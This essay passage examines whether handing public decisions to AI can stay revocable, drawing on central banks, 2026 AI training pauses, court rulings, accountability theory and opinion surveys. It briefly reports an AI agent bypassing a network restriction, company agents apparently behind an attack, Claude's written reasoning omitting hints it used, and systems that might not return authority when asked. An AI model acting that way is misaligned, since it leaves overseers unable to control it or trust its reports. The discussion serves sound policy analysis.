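Governments have sometimes deliberately made it hard to take back authority they have delegated. A government that promises low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so inflation rises even if the government meant to keep its promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this kind of problem in 1977. From the late 1980s, many countries dealt with it by giving control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers could not easily overrule.

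Most governments that gave authority to central banks kept a way to overrule them. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government override the bank's goal, but only publicly and for up to twelve months at a time. Britain's Bank of England Act of 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances, but they lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. No British government has used this power. The European Central Bank is the hardest to overrule, because its independence rests on a treaty that can't be changed unless every member state agrees.

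Outright repeal of central bank independence has been rare, but political leaders willing to accept the consequences have often regained control by other means. Argentina's president forced out the central bank's governor in 2010, and two years later Congress let the bank lend more to the government. Turkey's president dismissed three governors in less than two years, between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

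Central banks therefore show that a democracy can delegate an important decision for decades and still take it back. The comparison is much weaker for an AI that steers a whole society. A central bank has a few instruments and a narrow goal, and a monthly figure shows roughly how well it is doing. Its committee typically meets about eight times a year, which gives critics weeks to study each decision. Governors' terms end, and hundreds of economists outside the bank could replace them. Being hard to overrule also makes a central bank's promise believable, whereas a city would gain little by making its budget system hard to remove.

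### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can stop their own systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed a network restriction, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

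Two rivals interrupted valuable work within weeks of discovering a problem, though no court had ordered them to, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But the known pauses were short, and each company could count on the other having similar troubles. A company also can't revoke authority in response to misuse it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

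More importantly, the companies stopped training and testing, and nobody had to take over a job the paused systems had been doing. A council that removed its AI in May would need someone to write a budget by the end of June.

Anthropic's figures suggest that such dependence can grow quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures deserve some caution, because the work was under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Anthropic had the same power to switch Claude off in both months. But if the figures are roughly right, withdrawing Claude from that role in February would have disrupted almost nothing, while doing so in August would have left people to lead a quarter of the work again. They probably still could have, since they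 had been doing it six months earlier.

### Ways to keep authority revocable

If the system's authority expired every two years unless the council renewed it, a council too divided to renew it would get the decision back automatically. But renewal can become a habit. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An expiry date would work better if the council had to run the city without the system for a time before renewing it, because the council would then learn whether it still could.

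Giving AI a narrow mandate limits how much authority might have to be taken back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI autonomy in particular fields, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason people have to get round it, and countries that keep to it may fall behind those that don't. They also want researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. A city could easily publish how many of its decisions took effect without human involvement, and how many of its staff could make those decisions themselves.

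Some writers on AI risk think AIs might choose to return decisions to people, which these writers call handback. An AI might do this because it concludes that people handed over authority too early, because it has finished a limited task, such as getting through a dangerous period, or because it finds that it can go no further without becoming too capable to be trusted. On this view, people should keep their own decision-making institutions intact so that those institutions can take over again.

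Keeping the institutions may not be enough to let people take authority back. In most accounts of a handover, people still answer the AIs' questions and comment on their proposals. Critics of the idea that authority can be handed back object that reviewing proposals doesn't exercise the skills of producing them, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice. People learn to judge hard decisions by making them, and those are often the first decisions they hand over. Their comments could sound competent for years after they had lost the ability to do the work. The loss would go unnoticed longest if the handover went well, because nobody would need to step in.

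The objection seems right, and the remedy is for people to keep practicing the work. A council could write every third budget itself, or have a small team write a complete rival budget each year without seeing the system's. This would be expensive and sometimes produce worse budgets, but the council would probably have to accept that to keep its ability to revoke the system's authority. Handback also depends on the AI's willingness. A well-meaning system would probably return a decision if asked, but people most need to be able to revoke authority from a system that wouldn't.

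The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would keep the ability to turn back mainly by gaining time. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They slow the discovery of better algorithms and make AI research public, so that outsiders can judge the risks before anyone takes an irreversible step.

Readers questioned how well the delay would hold. One read the plan as assuming that the treaty would eventually collapse and aiming to get alignment research far enough ahead before then. Others noted that the plan allows much new computing capacity, so a single algorithmic breakthrough could have a much larger effect than it would today. One preferred heavy restrictions on computing power, which he thought might provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. The project replied to calls for stricter secrecy that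 limiting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to assess the dangers. The project included a longer ban, Plan S, as an alternative and accepted that it might be better.

### The risk of never letting go

Keeping humans in control forever could also make mistakes permanent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and warns that it "could be a grave mistake" to refuse control to aligned AI. *The last era of human mistakes* predicts that good enough AI will catch serious human errors in any field where people want it to. A government that kept its veto could use it for centuries to protect a cruel practice, as governments once protected slavery.

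People could eventually abolish slavery in law, however, because no earlier generation had been able to bind them permanently. In the worst case for human control, a small group uses obedient AI to make itself impossible to remove, and the group's veto would protect nobody else. This is a good argument against permanent rule by anyone, but it gives little support to an irrevocable handover to AI, which would take the same chance on a different ruler.

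A revocable handover avoids much of the difficulty, because people can try the AI's judgment and keep it if it proves better. Defenders of a full handover can still object that people would revoke the AI's authority just when it was correcting a moral error they wanted to keep. That could delay an improvement for a long time, but later voters could restore the authority, whereas people who had irrevocably handed it to the wrong system could not correct their mistake.

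## Who answers for the decision: law, legitimacy and public opinion

Suppose the city's AI system closes a clinic and a patient sues. If the council voted for the closure, the court can examine the council's reasons. But if the closure took effect because nobody objected, the patient's lawyer may first have to show that anyone made a decision. Judges and legislators have drawn the line between advice and decision in different places.

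### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

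The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule simply by employing someone to sign the letters. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

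In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be the decision. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU judges were also concerned that if only the bank's letter counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of its method, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an automated decision outside the three exceptions is unlawful even if nobody complains.

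The ruling comes close to making real authority a legal test. A bank whose staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores can't rely on staff signatures to show that people made the decisions. This supports the view that advice can determine the outcome before anyone takes the last step. People who hold that view often conclude that the remaining human approval can be removed, but the judges concluded that the protections against automated decisions should start earlier.

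A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among several might not count as a decision. The judges gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and, as with VioGén, a high rate of agreement wouldn't show whether staff had really checked the score. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British test to whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". That is a better test, but an applicant who sees only the letter will find it hard to tell whether the decision met it.

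Article 22 also protects only individuals whose personal data a system has processed. Closing a clinic may affect 9,000 people more than any credit score would, but a system can choose which clinic to close without processing data about any of them. Europe's best-known rule on automated decisions therefore covers much of administration but very little policy-making.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

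An Australian court examined a tax officer's thinking to determine whether the officer had made a decision. In November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, which included some interest, by the end of January. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error and refused to waive most of the interest.

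All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

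Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mind behind every decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would see the letter as a decision. Without such a test, he reasoned, an agency could disown an official letter by giving evidence of what its officer had been thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

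The majority accepted that their test might not fit every legal question, so the ruling may not apply far beyond tax. But under that test, if an AI closed the clinic without human approval and no official had thought about it, there might be no decision to close it, and the city could stand by the choices it liked and disown the others. The European judges widened the idea of a decision to protect the person affected by it, whereas the Australian majority kept it narrow and left Pintarich to bear the cost of the tax office's mistake.

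Australian legislators typically deal with the problem by treating a computer's decision as that of a person whom the Act makes responsible. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, advises departments on this in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which it says is not official policy. A computer needs express authority from parliament to make a decision under an Act, and the Act must also name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. OPC suggests the minister or the head of the agency. It also allows the agency itself where the agency is a legal entity, even though this leaves no natural person responsible. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* describes a review that found 46 provisions in Australian Acts authorising automated decisions, some without safeguards.

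OPC distinguishes decisions that follow from objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. It warns that a program may apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should consider on their merits. In August 2026 the Australian parliament passed a disability support law that tests this distinction, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). Barlow wrote in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that the bill would allow automation even where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind. Under a law of this kind, the computer's output can stand in for the mental process that the Pintarich majority required.

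The government describes a more modest purpose. The Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* gives processing claims and payments as examples. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a legal power can be much wider than its first use. The Senate added a provision on human review of automated decisions, according to *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a summary by Plan Partners, a company that manages disability funding. ACOSS, which represents welfare organisations, still warned that the law could recreate the conditions behind Robodebt, abilityNEWS reported. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed general rules for automated government decisions in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. The government was unlikely to support her because it was still consulting on its own rules.

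### What oversight rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not forbid the last step from advice to authority. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most uses, nobody has to approve each output before it takes effect, so a system that acts unless someone vetoes it could comply. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

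These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets a public benefit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before the change, Johann Laux explained on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that the technical standards were missing. Under the Act, a human should reduce the risks, but companies had no agreed account of how. The list has no general category for budgets or cabinet decisions, so the postponed rules would cover a city's budget system only if it also did something on the list.

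American law probably leaves more room for delegation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that federal agencies could use machine learning to decide individual cases, and even to make some rules, without violating existing constitutional doctrines. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A machine-learning system needs a mathematical objective, which is more exact than most instructions from Congress. Courts also decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so an accurate program could do well on that test.

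Coglianese and Lehr's defense of delegation assumes that officials choose the objective. That assumption fit the systems of 2017, which typically predicted one quantity, such as the chance that a restaurant would fail an inspection. A language model that writes budgets does not use a formula in which officials have set the value of a library. A city that let the model decide the budget would also be delegating the choice of goals, which Coglianese and Lehr did not defend.

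In 2025 the US Supreme Court accepted an arrangement that looks much like "action unless vetoed", although it involved no AI. A private non-profit company estimates the cost of federal telephone and internet subsidies each quarter, and the estimates determine how much phone companies must pay. The estimates take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for fourteen days, and critics said the commission rubber-stamped them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* the justices held, 6–3, that the commission had kept the power to decide. The company works under detailed rules the commission wrote, so the case wouldn't automatically protect an AI with a looser mandate. But it suggests that American judges may accept this kind of arrangement even when the veto is rarely used.

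Other laws limit AI's role in particular decisions. A 2025 Virginia law bars officials from basing decisions on bail, sentencing or parole solely on an AI tool's recommendation. In the defence act signed in December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy statement is weaker than a ban with penalties, and it covers only how the president's decision is carried out, so it wouldn't stop a president from following an AI's advice to launch.

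The rules that keep AI out of public office are usually much older than AI. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make his decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a qualified voter could run, and a chatbot isn't one. But Miller was a qualified voter, and his name stayed on the ballot. He lost badly. If he had won and kept his promise, VIC would have made the decisions while Miller held the formal authority, and the rule about qualified voters would not have prevented it.

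### Who could answer for an AI

Under a widely used definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007, a person is accountable if she must explain her conduct to others who can question her, pass judgement and impose consequences. An AI can produce explanations, but they may not describe what caused its choice. In 2025 Anthropic put hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a court would still have trouble treating one as a witness, because a model has no liberty or property to lose if its testimony is false.

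Imposing consequences on an AI system is harder still. A city can switch the system off, which prevents further harm as dismissing an official does. But the threat of shutdown may not make the system more careful, and a patient who lost her clinic may not feel that anyone has been punished. The philosopher John Danaher called this last problem a retribution gap. A defender of giving AI this authority could reply that officials need threats because their interests differ from the public's, while developers can train an AI to be careful from the start. That is a good reply if the training worked, but accountability matters most when the training failed.

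The more common reply is that people can answer for the AI. But it is fair to hold them responsible only if they had the information, time and power to prevent the harm.

The official who reviews the AI's output is often the worst person to hold responsible for the decision. Laux described what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the human takes the blame and so protects the technology, as the crumple zone of a car collapses to protect the passengers. Laux's example was the Boeing 737 MAX. After its two crashes, people first blamed the pilots and only later the automatic flight-control system.

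The case of the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had made such a crash harder to prevent, for instance by disabling the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving. A council member who gets 900 pages three weeks before a deadline could similarly take most of the blame for a decision while being only partly at fault.

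Developers have more power to prevent errors, and courts can make them pay. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The only individual charged over the crashes in that investigation was a former test pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. A company can pay a great deal without any person being held responsible. A developer is also a poor substitute for a politician, because it can answer for a defect in the system, but residents who disagree with a policy, such as closing the clinic instead of raising taxes, can't vote the developer out.

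Auditors can find and publish errors, but they answer only for the quality of the audit and usually cannot stop the system they examine.

That leaves the minister or agency head, whom Australian law already makes responsible. Australia's disability scheme has more than 700,000 participants. Spending one minute on one decision for each of them would take its chief executive more than six working years, so nobody can expect her to answer for each decision as if she had considered it. She can answer for choosing the system, measuring its errors and leaving it on after they came to light. This works quite well in administration, where mistakes add up to an error rate that someone can measure and publish. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits affair, and two months later voters again made the prime minister's party the largest in parliament. Some victims must have found that bitter,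 but voters had been able to judge the government.

Holding a minister answerable for an AI's decision works less well for steering decisions, such as whether to enter a war. The minister could defend the choice only by citing the system's good record, and a single war can't show how often the system gets such decisions wrong. Ministers already rely on generals, but an inquiry can question a general and a court can punish him, so he and the minister both answer for the decision. If an AI decides, only the minister answers for it, and she may know little about why the AI chose as it did.

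The crumple zone offers some support for taking the last step. If a reviewer can't really stop a decision, her signature mainly gives her superiors someone to blame. Removing her and naming a minister as responsible would make responsibility clearer. The same reasoning counts against removing a reviewer who has the time and knowledge to refuse.

### Whether good results are enough

People might object to an AI's authority even if someone always answered for its mistakes, and even if it made none. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that handing decisions to AI would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. We don't let children vote, and we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop. Most voters know little about what they vote on. We already hand decisions to elected representatives.

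These comparisons leave out the say that people keep or later gain. Voters can remove a representative, children grow up and get the vote, and a patient can refuse the treatment that experts developed. A handover to AI would resemble these cases if citizens could reverse it, but a permanent one would be more like denying children the vote even after they grow up.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that AIs with better moral judgement than ours would notice if disenfranchisement was wrong, and would then leave people to run their own lives. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests why this might not satisfy anyone. He holds that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere. Similarly, if an AI left people alone because it judged this best, they would keep their freedom only as long as it didn't change its mind, and Bentham's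 Bulldog wants AIs that change their minds about morality.

Another argument for a handover concerns digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if they come to outnumber people enormously, a society run by humans would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Anyone who accepts that such minds matter morally has to take this seriously, but it supports giving them a share in government rather than sole control. Votes for digital minds would also need new rules, because a company could otherwise give itself a million votes by running a million copies of one model.

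The essay proposes a compromise in which people control the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This would answer much of the objection, but it would also leave people in charge of every budget, clinic and war in today's politics. The compromise therefore concedes nearly everything in dispute about whether AI should govern a city.

Danaher argues the other side in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He starts from old arguments about rule by the wise. Even if some people reliably know better, others can reasonably refuse to obey them when they can't follow or question the reasons. Algorithms make this problem worse, because their usefulness may come from finding patterns no person can follow. Danaher doubts that human review or published code would solve it, since reviewers may understand the system no better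 than anyone else.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a justification of power has to cover what it is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. On this view, an AI could choose the right budget by a fair procedure and still lack the standing to impose it. Lazar also thinks that those who govern owe explanations to the whole community, because citizens need them to judge whether anyone is misusing power. A letter telling the patient why her clinic closed would not fulfil that duty, because it would explain the decision only to her.

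Those who care most about results can best reply that democracies already accept rule by people whom nobody elected. Constitutional judges overturn popular laws, and central bankers raise the cost of mortgages. Citizens tolerate this because elected parliaments set up the courts and central banks and expect them to do better than politicians would. If citizens voted to give an AI similar authority, that authority would also have a democratic origin. And if the AI's decisions saved many thousands of lives, anyone who insisted that humans make the decisions would have to explain why that mattered more than those lives.

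Much of this is compatible with Lazar's requirement about who exercises power. An AI would have a fair claim to act on citizens' behalf if they renewed its limited mandate by vote and a named minister had to explain its choices. The claim is weaker for steering than for setting interest rates, because citizens would be delegating the choice of goals. It fails for a permanent handover, which would bind people not yet born at the time of the vote. Neither side's argument settles how many lives saved would justify overriding the people's right to decide. But the instrumental view needs evidence that AI governs better, and no such evidence exists yet for the large questions.

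### Surveys of public and expert opinion

Whether people say they would accept an AI's authority depends heavily on how researchers ask. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving the seats to an algorithm. About 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent opposed the idea in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States. But the question combined two proposals, so someone angry at politicians could have said yes to have fewer of them, without thinking much about the algorithm.

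Americans gave a different impression when the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 of them in June 2025 how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most respondents wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. This fits the division between administration and steering, although searching for fraud is also closer to advice than governing is.

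An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) separates advice from decision more cleanly. They gave 572 people in Germany one of three descriptions of how the EU might settle its budget: politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or the two worked together. Participants rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. They tended to see a decision by AI alone as illegitimate on all three counts. In British studies published in 2024, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues likewise found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than human decision-makers.

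These experiments suggest that giving AI the final decision matters to the public even where taking its advice doesn't. But they can't show how people would react to a system they knew. Starke and Lünich's participants read a short description in 2020, before most of them could have used a capable chatbot. The description didn't include a track record, such as five years of correct revenue forecasts, or a decision that affected them personally, such as closing their clinic.

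Trust in AI differs widely between countries, but the differences are hard to interpret. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) found that 57 per cent in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. People may trust AI more where they have seen more benefit from it, or where they trust officials less. Online samples in poorer countries also tend to include too many educated city dwellers. And people can be willing to trust a system's output without wanting it to govern.

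Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but not about its effect on politics. In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. For elections, 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. Pew didn't ask the experts whether AI should make public decisions, and people who build a technology have no special authority on that question.

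A government can use stated support in surveys to judge whether a handover would face resistance. Such support is weak evidence that the AI would decide well, since respondents have never seen one govern. It also isn't consent, because someone who supports a hypothetical algorithm in a survey hasn't agreed to obey a particular system with a particular owner. A city could learn more by describing its own system to two random groups of residents. One group would read that the AI's budget takes effect if the council votes for it, and the other that it takes effect after fourteen days unless the council votes it down. The city could then tell both groups that the budget had closed a clinic by mistake, and ask whom they blamed.
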